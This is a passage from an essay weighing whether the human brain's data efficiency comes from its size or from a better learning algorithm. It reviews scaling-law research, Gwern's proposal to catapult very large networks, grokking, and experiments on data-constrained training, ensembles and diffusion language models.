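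In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that the exponent depends on the data. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text. From these two measurements they predict the exponent for limited data, without fitting anything to the training results. The predictions closely match the results of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style language models on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia text.

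That result is impressive, and it poses a problem for the view that people have a larger β. But both families are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and they learn in much the same way, so the formula may describe something they share. It would be stronger evidence against a larger β in people if it also predicted the exponent for learners very different from transformers.

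Other work suggests that scaling laws come from the learner, or at least not from power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that networks show power-law improvement even when their training data, random walks on a graph, contain no power laws. It also finds that the data exponent falls steadily as the training text becomes more complex, from a language in which each token depends only on the one before up to natural language, so data clearly matter too. Its discussion adds that a better training algorithm could substantially alter the scaling laws if it helped networks of some sizes more than others.

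*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) traces the exponent to redundancy in how a learner represents its data. In the mathematical model it analyses, a learner with a less redundant representation improves faster, so two learners can have different exponents on the same text if they encode it differently. A brain that represented sentences more compactly than a transformer could therefore have the larger β, though nobody has measured this for brains.

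*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic features of training fix the exponents, and that changes in data or architecture alter only the constants in front of them, which leaves less room for either explanation of the exponent. If brains belonged to the same class of learners, their advantage would have to be in B. A 26-fold reduction in B is larger than we would expect from a routine design change, but the proposal doesn't rule it out. The proposal also allows for other classes with better exponents, and a brain might belong to one of them.

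The theory is too incomplete to settle this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of architecture, but that current theory only partly explains why. It also notes that the rigorous results cover much simpler models than transformers. We can't expect those results to determine the exponent of a brain.

A learner might also do better by choosing its data. When examples arrive at random, most repeat what an experienced learner already knows, which is one reason progress slows. Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that a learner could beat the usual power law by keeping only the most useful examples. Wang and colleagues point out that this theory covers a simple linear learner and assumes that whoever selects the examples already knows the right answers. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) suggests that pruning the data, or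 presenting it in a better order, might improve the exponent in more general settings, but leaves this for future work.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general result. Under certain smoothness conditions, a far smaller set of weighted examples can replace a very large dataset and leave the learning problem almost unchanged. Their method groups similar examples, then keeps a few from each group and weights them so that they have the same averages as the whole. In principle, performance can then improve with data much faster than it would under a slow power law. This shows that a few examples can contain what matters, but the method needs the full dataset to choose them, so it doesn't explain how a child would find them.

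People have some control over what they learn from. A child can ask about a word she didn't understand, while a language model is trained on whatever text comes next. If such questions make each sentence more useful, part of the human advantage comes from better data, and a model that could choose its own lessons might benefit in the same way. In the formula, this would still look like a smaller B or a larger β, because D is the number of tokens, regardless of how informative they are. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a related DeepSeek finding that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

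### Byrnes on the brain's algorithm

The formula implies that a person's data term must be unusually good if people have low loss, but it doesn't explain why. Steven Byrnes offers an explanation from neuroscience that doesn't depend on the Chinchilla constants. He thinks the brain runs a different kind of learning algorithm from any that developers now use, and that a machine could learn as people do, from scratch, on one consumer gaming graphics card. Such a card has room for perhaps tens of billions of parameters, so if he is right, learning as people do doesn't require 100 trillion.

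Besides lifelong learning and the circuits of the cortex, Byrnes points to two differences in how brains learn. One is that the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which it builds a model of the world, predicts what various actions would lead to, and learns from the results. The other is that training pushes a language model directly towards producing the same next token as the person who wrote the text. Byrnes thinks that brains have no equivalent of this, and that a child copies her father because she has seen what he did and wants to do the same.

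Model-based learning can save data. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of other players, by practising inside its own learned simulation of the game. It did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The amount of data an artificial learner needs therefore depends partly on its method, but we can't infer from one game how much data the same approach would save in learning a language.

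Byrnes is cautious about counting imagined practice as a saving. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. Byrnes says he would still care about the 40 million even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally. A person who replays a memory or imagines a game of chess is mostly not attending to anything else, so mental practice takes time that could have gone to new experience. If that is right, the human advantage can't come from fitting vast numbers of extra examples into the same childhood. Another commenter suggested that much faster unconscious simulations might supply those examples, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

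He also concedes that the rival account, in which size alone makes the brain data-efficient, "hangs together". He says it is popular among people who work on language models because it fits the idea that scale is all they need.

Two learners can have different algorithms and the same loss surface, so the brain could work differently and still need just as much data at a given size. To argue that it needs less, Byrnes relies on things people can do after the limited experience of childhood that no existing program can do. His main example is driving.

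### Gwern's objection to the extrapolation

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, accepts Patel's algebra but thinks it addresses the wrong question. The Chinchilla researchers were looking for the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They used one older kind of transformer, ordinary text, and training settings chosen largely by rule of thumb. They weren't trying to get as much as possible out of each token, so there is no reason to expect their formula to show how little text a network could learn from.

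Gwern says that researchers who do try to reduce the data requirement routinely cut it by about a factor of ten, by training for several epochs, combining the predictions of several networks, or using stronger weight decay. He thinks the formula gives only a loose lower bound on how data-efficient a network could be under a different training regime. He compares Patel's argument to a forecast based on recurrent networks, an older design that scaled poorly in measurements from 2020. Anyone who treated those measurements as a limit on all neural networks would have concluded that today's models were impossible.

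This is a good reason not to treat the 2022 constants as a law of nature, but it gives less support to the trade-off view. A tenfold gain from better training, multiplied by the saving from infinite parameters, would reduce DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion tokens to between about 160 and 900 billion, depending on which of the four sets of constants we use. That is still more than 500 times as much text as an adult has encountered. Gwern expects much larger gains from a training regime designed for very large networks, but nobody has yet demonstrated them at that scale.

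His objection also brings him closer to Patel than it first appears. A training method that lets a network of a given size learn from less data changes B or β, so a network trained that way is on a different curve from the Chinchilla models. Patel claims only that making current models larger won't move them to a better curve, not that artificial networks can never reach one. The remaining dispute is whether the better curve requires a new algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or familiar networks with far more parameters and different training.

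### Where the argument could fail

Patel's conclusion could be wrong even though his algebra is right. The most obvious weak point is how the formula behaves at extreme sizes. It adds the size term to the data term, so for a given amount of text, the data term is the same however large the network is. If the data term instead shrank slightly as networks grew, in proportion to 1/N^0.05, going from 10 billion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the text needed by a further factor of about five. For a further factor of 1,000, the exponent would have to be about 0.21, and the data term would have fallen by two thirds between the smallest and largest networks in the 2022 experiments. An effect that large would have been hard to miss, so it would have to appear only in networks larger than those tested.

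The little relevant evidence weighs against the trade-off view. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had higher losses than the formula predicts, while the trade-off view requires lower ones. The cause might be poor settings for such short runs, so this is weak evidence about what a well-trained network would do.

The argument also depends on counting only words. Patel estimates that a person's sensory input from birth to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 300 billion tokens and 100 trillion synapses, the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.95, almost the same as Chinchilla's. The human advantage would then disappear without any change to the constants. However, a formula for text may not apply to a mixture of sights and sounds, and a second of vision may not teach as much as the equivalent number of words. Patel and Byrnes both reply that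 people who are blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the volume of sensory data isn't what matters.

Evolution might instead have supplied the missing data, but Patel thinks the genome is far too small to store anything like the parameters of a trained model, which take up terabytes. He suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals for the learner to pursue. A brain with better settings and goals would learn more from each sentence, so this explanation is a version of the different-curve view. Evolution's role would undermine his conclusion only if the genome also passed on a substantial amount of knowledge.

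Finally, human ability may not depend on low loss. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that people would be far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so that standard is an unfair measure of human learning. If people do predict that poorly, a loss of 3.49 for an adult might be roughly right. Another reader pointed out that a small improvement in loss can greatly improve some skills, and that a large enough model might cross a threshold beyond which it could learn new tasks from very few examples.

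Both objections weaken the argument from the formula, but they don't establish the trade-off view. Unlike an adult, an artificial network with a loss of 3.49 can't hold a sensible conversation or follow a long argument. If the two really have the same loss, something else must explain this difference in ability, and we can't use a formula for loss to determine whether it is the brain's size or the way the brain learns.

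## The proposal that very large networks need different training

The brain's size and its way of learning may be parts of the same explanation. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, argues that a very large network could learn from very little data, but only if developers trained it in a way that suits its size. Under this proposal, the brain is both over-parameterised, as the trade-off view holds, and on a better curve than today's models, as the different-curve view holds. Gwern drafted the essay in April 2024, published it in June 2026, and rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely".

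Gwern thinks that memorising gets in the way of understanding. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps and tends to settle on the nearest solution that predicts the data well. According to him, that solution is mostly memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, which work on ordinary text but fail on unusual problems. Reaching a solution that captures the real rules behind the data may require large changes to most of the parameters, and the usual methods would need an enormous amount of text to make those changes.

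Gwern would start with a network so large that smooth paths lead from poor solutions to good ones. He would train it on a small, varied and heavily filtered collection of text. He would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A very high rate would move the network out of a poor solution, and a lower rate would let it settle into a better one. Because the parameters keep moving, the network would retain few details of the text, and it would appear to be failing for most of its training.

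The proposal draws on four findings about artificial networks, all from 2022 or earlier, and on several facts about people.

### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected a model with too many parameters to do badly on new examples, because it would fit the noise in its training data. Double descent is an exception, in which the error on new examples falls, then rises, then falls again as researchers add parameters. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains.

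Suppose we want to draw a curve through ten noisy measurements. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all the points in only one way, so it has to swing wildly to reproduce the noise. A curve with a thousand can pass through them in endless ways, and common fitting methods tend to produce one that bends less.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to about three decades before its rediscovery and reproduces it in a simple linear model, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the effect is strongest when many of the training labels are wrong, and weaker when training stops early. That may be why scaling studies of language models, including the Chinchilla study, generally don't show it, an absence noted in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*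 (2025).

Like Hinton's digit network, double descent shows that a learner with far more connections than examples doesn't have to overfit. It also shows that a larger network can do better on the same data, but the Chinchilla formula already implies that. Double descent doesn't suggest that a larger network would reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of calculations. A typical task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In some runs the networks soon gave the right answer for every calculation in their training data but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training on the same data, they began to get the rest right too. The smaller the training set, the longer this took.

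The usual explanation involves weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters. A network needs large parameters to store thousands of separate answers, but a rule that produces all of them can work with smaller ones, so the memorised solution becomes steadily harder to maintain. Gwern thinks the network eventually loses that solution and learns the rule.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how this delay depends on size. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of all possible modular division problems. They counted how many epochs each network took to solve the unseen problems, and how many it took to memorise an equally large table of random answers. Larger networks were faster at both, but size sped up memorising more. By their fitted formula, a network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise a table that fills half its capacity,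 and about 37 epochs to memorise one that fills a tenth.

So the large networks memorised first and found the rule later. Smaller networks that could still learn the task found the rule without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the answers. With the largest tables, no network size consistently showed the delay. These results fit Gwern's claim that grokking requires a large network and a small dataset, but they also show that a network can find a rule without memorising first. Every network in the main experiments trained on half of the problems, so those experiments don't show whether a larger network could find the rule from fewer.

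Language is a harder case, since no single rule generates it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training. They found it only for some groups of training texts. The loss on these texts levelled off early, and the model improved on related test questions only later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no point at which the model as a whole went from memorising to generalising.

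It's doubtful whether this is the same phenomenon. OLMoE read its training text roughly once, and Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised when the model's loss on it became and stayed low. They acknowledge that this could happen before the model had read the text, in which case it had already generalised from other texts. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, a commentary on Gwern's essay, Goedecke takes Li and colleagues' study as a sign of how hard it is to tell grokking from ordinary generalisation. He thinks Gwern's real claim is that language models have at least one more large leap in generalisation ahead.

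### The catapult effect

The term "catapult" comes from *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), which explains how networks can survive training steps that ought to make the error grow without limit. A network with only two parameters, u and v, is enough to show the mechanism. Let its output be f = uv, let the correct output be zero, and let the loss be f²/2. The curvature, λ = u² + v², measures how sharply the loss rises around a solution. One training step with learning rate η changes the output and the curvature as follows:

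f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²)

λ → λ − ηf²(4 − ηλ)

When f is small, the first line multiplies it by about 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks if ηλ is less than 2. If ηλ is more than 2, each step overshoots zero by more than the last. This would never stop if the curvature were fixed, but the growing error makes the second line matter, and that line reduces the curvature as long as ηλ is below 4.

With η = 1, λ = 2.5 and f = 0.1, the error grows to 0.42 in five steps, while the curvature falls to 1.95. The error then shrinks almost to zero, and the network settles in a region where the curvature is about 1.26, roughly half its starting value. According to the 2020 article, the highest learning rate that still works in larger networks is roughly 12/λ for a common type of unit, which is six times the limit for a network whose curvature can't change.

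Many researchers think that flatter solutions generalise better, because small changes to their parameters do less harm. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found that linear networks generalised best in this catapult phase, but noted that theory doesn't yet explain what large learning rates do in non-linear networks.

In these studies the catapult happens near the start of training, before the network has memorised anything. Gwern's idea that repeated catapults would free a network from a memorised solution goes well beyond their findings. He cites experiments in which repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate helped smaller networks, but says almost nobody has tried it on large language models.

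### Robust fitting and the number of parameters

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and more than ten years of attempted defences haven't eliminated them. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a theorem that suggests one reason. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each consisting of d numbers, more closely than the noise should allow. Let L be the most that its output can change when the input changes by one unit. Then L must be at least √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

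The proof starts from the fact that, in many dimensions and under the theorem's assumptions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Its chance of matching n noisy labels by luck is therefore only around e^(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them can be expected to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

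A network can fit n examples with about n parameters, but to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant L near 1, it needs about nd, where d is the dimension of each input. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) sets out the assumptions, including noisy labels and a particular kind of input distribution. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers sequences in which each example depends on the one before, which is closer to text. This result is a theorem, not a test on language models.

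Gwern takes the result to mean that image networks are at least a hundred times too small, and that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters, which is about the number of synapses in the brain. But the theorem only sets a minimum number of parameters, and a network above it can still be fragile. The minimum also rises with the number of examples, so a learner with less data needs fewer parameters to be robust.

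The theorem Gwern uses applies to networks that fit the noise in their training data, which requires memorising, but he expects a catapulted network to memorise very little. He even suggests that a tiny network might resist adversarial examples if it found the right rule. The theorem therefore can't explain why a brain that learns the way he proposes would need so many synapses.

### Forgetting, savants and sleep

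Gwern writes that GPT-3 could memorise entire pages after one pass, which hardly anyone can do without special techniques. An ordinary network with 100 trillion parameters should have a superb memory, so human forgetfulness is reasonable evidence that the brain isn't just a very large ordinary network. It is weaker evidence for catapulting, because the brain might discard what it has no use for, and people can learn the whole Koran by heart if they practise. Gwern also cites research on spaced repetition, a method of timed review, in which better memory seems to help people understand abstract material. This is some evidence against the idea that memorising prevents abstraction.

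Childhood amnesia, the loss of nearly all memories from the first years of life, prompted the essay. Children have more synapses than adults, so the cause can't be a lack of room. Gwern proposes that the brain destroys the early memories by reusing its synapses as it searches for better solutions. But he also reports that traces of these memories still show up in reaction times and in the recognition of blurred images. If the memories are partly intact, adults may only have lost the ability to retrieve them. Language and motor skills from the same years also survive.

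Savants are people with one extraordinary ability, often alongside severe disabilities. Kim Peek reportedly memorised every book read to him from the age of about 16 months, but couldn't explain many common proverbs. Among roughly 100 well-described savants, the highest IQ was 114. Gwern compares savants to language models, which know a great deal and reason unevenly. Savants are his weakest human evidence. There are few cases, they were noticed because they were so unusual, and many involved brain damage that could have impaired reasoning directly. The mathematician John von Neumann had a famous memory and was also one of the most productive thinkers of his century. To reconcile him with the comparison, Gwern has to argue that he was less original than Kurt Gödel, which is true of almost everyone.

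The argument from sleep has a more definite mechanism. According to a theory by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, synapses grow stronger as we learn during the day, which uses more energy, and sleep weakens them all. This closely resembles weight decay. But language model training already applies weight decay at every step, so the resemblance doesn't explain why brains would need less data than models do. Fruit flies also sleep, so sleep alone doesn't show that very large networks need to catapult.

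Gwern also asks why intelligent animals have such long childhoods. Larger artificial networks learn more from each example from the start of training, so animals with large brains should mature quickly. Their long childhoods would make more sense if their brains, like some networks, performed badly until late in training. They would also make more sense if bodies take years to grow, or if skills take years of experience to acquire.

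These facts make Gwern's proposal more interesting but hardly more probable. They were all known before he made it, and he doesn't derive a number from it that someone could check against them.

### The test and what it would cost

Gwern wants somebody to train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. The larger figure is a rough guess based on his estimate that models at the level of GPT-4 have about 1 trillion, and on grokking experiments, where networks are often several orders of magnitude larger than their tasks seem to require. The network would be dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. It would also be deep and narrow, because he thinks wide networks memorise more. It would train on about 100 million words, for several epochs if necessary. He expects little progress on new problems at first, then sudden improvement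 on many tasks at once.

By the rule that training takes 6 × N × D operations, one epoch with 100 trillion parameters would need about 8 × 10^22, roughly a seventh of the computation used to train Chinchilla. A thousand epochs would need eight or nine times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, counting only the 49 billion parameters that model uses on each token. The cost depends mainly on how many epochs the network needs before it improves, which nobody knows. Goedecke suggests a few tens of billions of dollars and repeats an estimate of $3 billion to $10 billion from Anthropic's model Fable, but shows no calculation for either. He thinks finding a company willing to keep paying for months without seeing any progress might be as hard as solving the technical problems.

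Gwern also describes cheaper trials. Researchers could set aside the 0.1% of arithmetic problems that are hardest for a language model and look for a training schedule that makes small models improve on them faster. They could also check whether catapulting makes a small image network resist adversarial examples, which might take only one graphics card.

### Objections

One reader objected that networks don't need to overfit and then grok, because with good regularisation they can learn the general solution smoothly from the start. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) supports this by eliminating the delay before generalisation on the kind of arithmetic tasks that made grokking famous. It also produced the delay on images and language, which suggests that the delay depends more on how researchers set up the training than on the depth of what the network learns. *Grokking Beyond Neural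 Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) even found grokking in linear regression.

This objection undermines the idea that very large networks memorise first, but not the claim that they could generalise better from little data. As another reader replied, a network might benefit from its size without memorising first. Size and regularisation would then help, as Gwern claims, but for a different reason than he gives.

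Another objection is that compact priors explain more. If the genome encodes a few simple biases that give learning a good start, people would need less data even without catapults. The two explanations can overlap, since evolution might have supplied such a bias partly by adjusting how strongly the brain regularises itself.

Readers also complained that the essay still reads like a document from 2024. Gwern has added later work in which heavy weight decay and repeated data helped, but on networks far smaller than the ones he has in mind. Goedecke mentions two results that count against the proposal. Four years of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters, have not produced a leap in generalisation, and neither has an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data. He expects Gwern to answer that those models were too small and perhaps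 not trained for long enough.

That answer is consistent with the proposal, but it could be used to excuse any failure. A fairer test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same text of about 100 million words, both by Gwern's method and by the best conventional one, and compare them on hard problems from outside the training data. If he is right, the advantage of his method should increase with network size. If it stayed flat or shrank over a thousandfold increase in size, he would have little reason to expect a different result at 100 trillion parameters. To refute the proposal outright, somebody would have to train a network of that size for a number of epochs Gwern had accepted in advance, and find that it generalised no better than a much smaller one.

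## How far extra parameters can replace data in language models

Nobody has trained the 100-trillion-parameter network that Gwern wants, but several groups have run smaller versions of the experiment. They fix the amount of text, increase the parameters and computation, and measure how low the loss gets. If the trade-off view is right, a network far too large for its training text should nearly match a smaller one trained on much more.

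### Repeated text and surplus parameters

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Developers who run out of text can reuse it, but a token is presumably less useful the second time. To measure this, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with up to about 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Repeating the data a few times worked almost as well as using new data. A network with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

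They kept the shape of the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant equal to 15.4. Each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs therefore count as 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 epochs count as 10.6, and no amount of repetition counts as more than 16.4.

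The formula treats parameters the same way, counting them in full up to the compute-optimal number for the text and discounting the rest with an R* of 5.3, so a network's effective size can never exceed 6.3 times the compute-optimal size. Muennighoff and colleagues justify this with an extreme case. In the Chinchilla formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training text is a billion tokens long or a single token. But 1 billion parameters would already be enough to learn a single token, so the other 9 billion wouldn't help.

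This formula supports the trade-off view much less than the original does. With an adult's 270 million tokens, 100 trillion synapses would count as only 87 million parameters. Endless rehearsal would make those tokens count as 4.4 billion, but the predicted loss would still be about 3.3, similar to that of a very small language model.

However, the evidence for discounting surplus parameters is weaker than for discounting repeated text. Across 182 runs, the unmodified formula explained 14% of the variation in loss. Discounting repeated text alone raised this to 74%, discounting surplus parameters alone raised it to only 17%, and discounting both raised it to 78%.

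Muennighoff and colleagues also excluded runs in which extra parameters or epochs had clearly made the loss worse, because their formula allows the loss to level off but not to rise. Among networks trained on 100 million tokens for one epoch, those with more than 2 billion parameters did noticeably worse than those with between 200 million and 1 billion. When the same amount of text was repeated, the best results came from networks with 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal number of parameters, trained for a similar multiple of epochs. Increasing either further made the results worse. The researchers suspected that with better regularisation the loss would level off instead of rising, but they didn't test this.

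### Fixed text and unlimited computation

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks of four sizes, with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest network did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size. The best loss they could get this way was 3.75.

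They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest network, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Now every increase in size lowered the loss, and the four results fitted a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

This supports the idea that a learner can have far more connections than its data seem to justify. The largest network had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the extra parameters still helped. But according to the curve, even an infinitely large network trained this way wouldn't get its loss below 3.43.

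Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the network with 1.4 billion parameters, and 2.29 times as much to match an infinitely large one. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to 100 trillion would therefore cut the text needed by less than a tenth.

That is much less than the 2022 Chinchilla formula predicts. The two formulas roughly agree between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, where the loss falls by 0.31 in Kim and colleagues' fit and by 0.36 in the Chinchilla formula. From 1.4 billion parameters to infinity, the Chinchilla formula predicts a further fall of 0.32, while Kim and colleagues' fit predicts only 0.04. Well-regularised networks get most of the benefit of extra parameters at a smaller size, so enlarging them further helps little.

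The limit comes from fitting three constants to four network sizes, so it could be wrong. Repeating the runs with different random starting points moved it by no more than 0.02, but this tests only the precision of the fit, not whether the curve has the right shape. The sizes span less than a factor of ten. Over such a short range, a component of the loss that falls very slowly with size could look like part of the limit, yet still fall meaningfully over the next factor of 70,000. Mlodozeniec and Frei found this sort of ambiguity in much larger collections of runs.

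### Many networks instead of one

Kim and colleagues reduced the amount of text needed further by dividing the parameters among several networks. They trained an ensemble of networks of the same size on the same text, each with different starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged their outputs. Even three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

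They suggest, based on earlier theory, that a text may contain several clues that are each enough for a good prediction, and that a single network tends to learn only one of them. Networks trained separately learn different clues, and their average uses them all. Consistent with this, the best ensembles came from members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which made each one worse on its own. With these settings, an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter networks would reach a loss of 3.27. If the size of each member also grew without limit, the loss would fall to 3.17, which the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. To match the best ensemble they actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, the ordinary method would need 3.75 times as much text.

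Averaging over many networks may replace data with parameters less than it appears to, because most of the benefit remained when Kim and colleagues got rid of the extra parameters. An ensemble of eight networks with 300 million parameters each had a loss of 3.32. They used it to generate new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new network of 300 million parameters on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained in the usual way. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters.

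The result was more surprising when the teacher was itself a single network of 300 million parameters. The student, which had the same size and design, performed better than its teacher and reached a loss of about 3.43, the estimated limit for an infinitely large network. A second round of training a small network therefore saved about as much data as an infinite number of parameters would have. Extra computation replaced data in these experiments, and a larger network was only one way to use it. This makes it harder to explain human learning by the number of synapses alone.

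The savings also don't seem to depend on the amount of text. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each method. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors were also close together. In the Chinchilla formula, their methods reduced the coefficient B but barely changed the exponent β. With an exponent of 0.235, a 5.17-fold saving requires B to be about a third smaller. A 120,000-fold saving, the difference between an adult and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would require B to be 16 times smaller.

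Their most impressive figure is a 17.5-fold saving in data, from an experiment that gave extra mathematical training to a network already trained on a large amount of text. They trained eight copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, each on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, while one copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repetition, and they used neither for the copy trained on the full collection. Llama 3.2 had also already learned a good deal of language and mathematics, which puts it closer to an educated adult taking up a new subject, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much text a network needs when it starts from nothing.

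### The Slowrun and newer scaling laws

Q Labs, a research laboratory, runs a public competition on the same question. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with as much computation as they like, and the entry with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks, with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, that did as well as a standard model would with 1 billion tokens, ten times as much data. Each network had 18 parameters per token of training text, and the ensemble had 180.

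The measured data saving depends on what counts as standard training. *q0* (2026) starts from a baseline that already matches a billion tokens of ordinary training. It reports that the competition compares each entry with a reference curve for three sizes of an open model called nanochat. The curve is nearly flat at this point, with a reference loss of 3.05 at 1 billion tokens and 2.97 at 1.4 billion. An entry that lowered its loss by 0.08 would therefore go from a tenfold saving to a fourteenfold one, so differences between these factors don't necessarily reflect large differences in ability.

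The 2023 formula didn't account for overfitting. To do so, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repeated text to the Chinchilla formula, and finds that even a version with one extra constant fits much better than the earlier laws. A weight decay of 1.0 reduces the overfitting by about 70%. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using additional computation mostly for more epochs, but the 2026 paper recommends a larger network instead after a certain number of repetitions, which depends on the amount of text.

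Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, start from a penalty with four extra constants:

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here R is the total number of epochs, U is again the number of different tokens, and P, δ, γ and κ are fitted. The penalty is larger for networks with more parameters and smaller when there is more text, so the effects of size and data no longer simply add up. It disappears when R is 1, so it can't explain why Muennighoff and colleagues' largest networks did worse after a single pass. Either those networks had poor settings or the penalty leaves something out.

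Baron and colleagues trained networks with 30 million to 398 million parameters on 25 million to 400 million tokens. They found that the best weight decay rises with the 0.4th power of network size, so a network ten times larger needs about two and a half times as much. It also rises with the number of epochs and falls with the amount of text. Earlier methods had kept it fixed. On 100 million tokens, the predicted loss for those methods was lowest at about 10^19 operations and rose with more computation. With settings that change with size, and with ensembles, the loss keeps falling as computation increases.

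On 100 million tokens, the loss fell from 3.35 to just under 3.20. These losses are probably comparable with the Slowrun's, because the same laboratory used the same collection of web text. If so, they correspond to savings of about fourfold and sixfold. Baron and colleagues also stress that an ensemble isn't equivalent to one network with the same total parameters. Enlarging a network makes it overfit sooner, while adding members to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting.

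These results support part of Gwern's proposal. Large networks trained on little text do need different training from small ones, and testing them only with the usual settings would have led to the wrong conclusion that size is harmful. But the training that works is familiar regularisation applied more strongly, without catapults. The loss improves smoothly as networks grow, and none of these experiments shows the sudden leap in generalisation that he expects.

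### Diffusion models and synthetic text

A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Each pass over the data hides different tokens, so repeating a sentence gives the model a different set of tokens to predict.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, compared diffusion models with ordinary language models on limited text. The ordinary model did better at first, but the diffusion model overtook it after enough passes over the same text. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, ended up ahead of an ordinary model trained under matched conditions. Another, with 1 billion parameters and trained on only 1 billion tokens, scored over 56% on HellaSwag,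 a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, and over 33% on MMLU. Guessing gives 25% on both. The MMLU score is modest, about half of Chinchilla's.

The most interesting finding for the trade-off view is that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones sooner when the networks are larger. This may be because diffusion training makes better use of surplus parameters, but larger ordinary models also overfit sooner, which would produce the same pattern even if diffusion training used those parameters no better.

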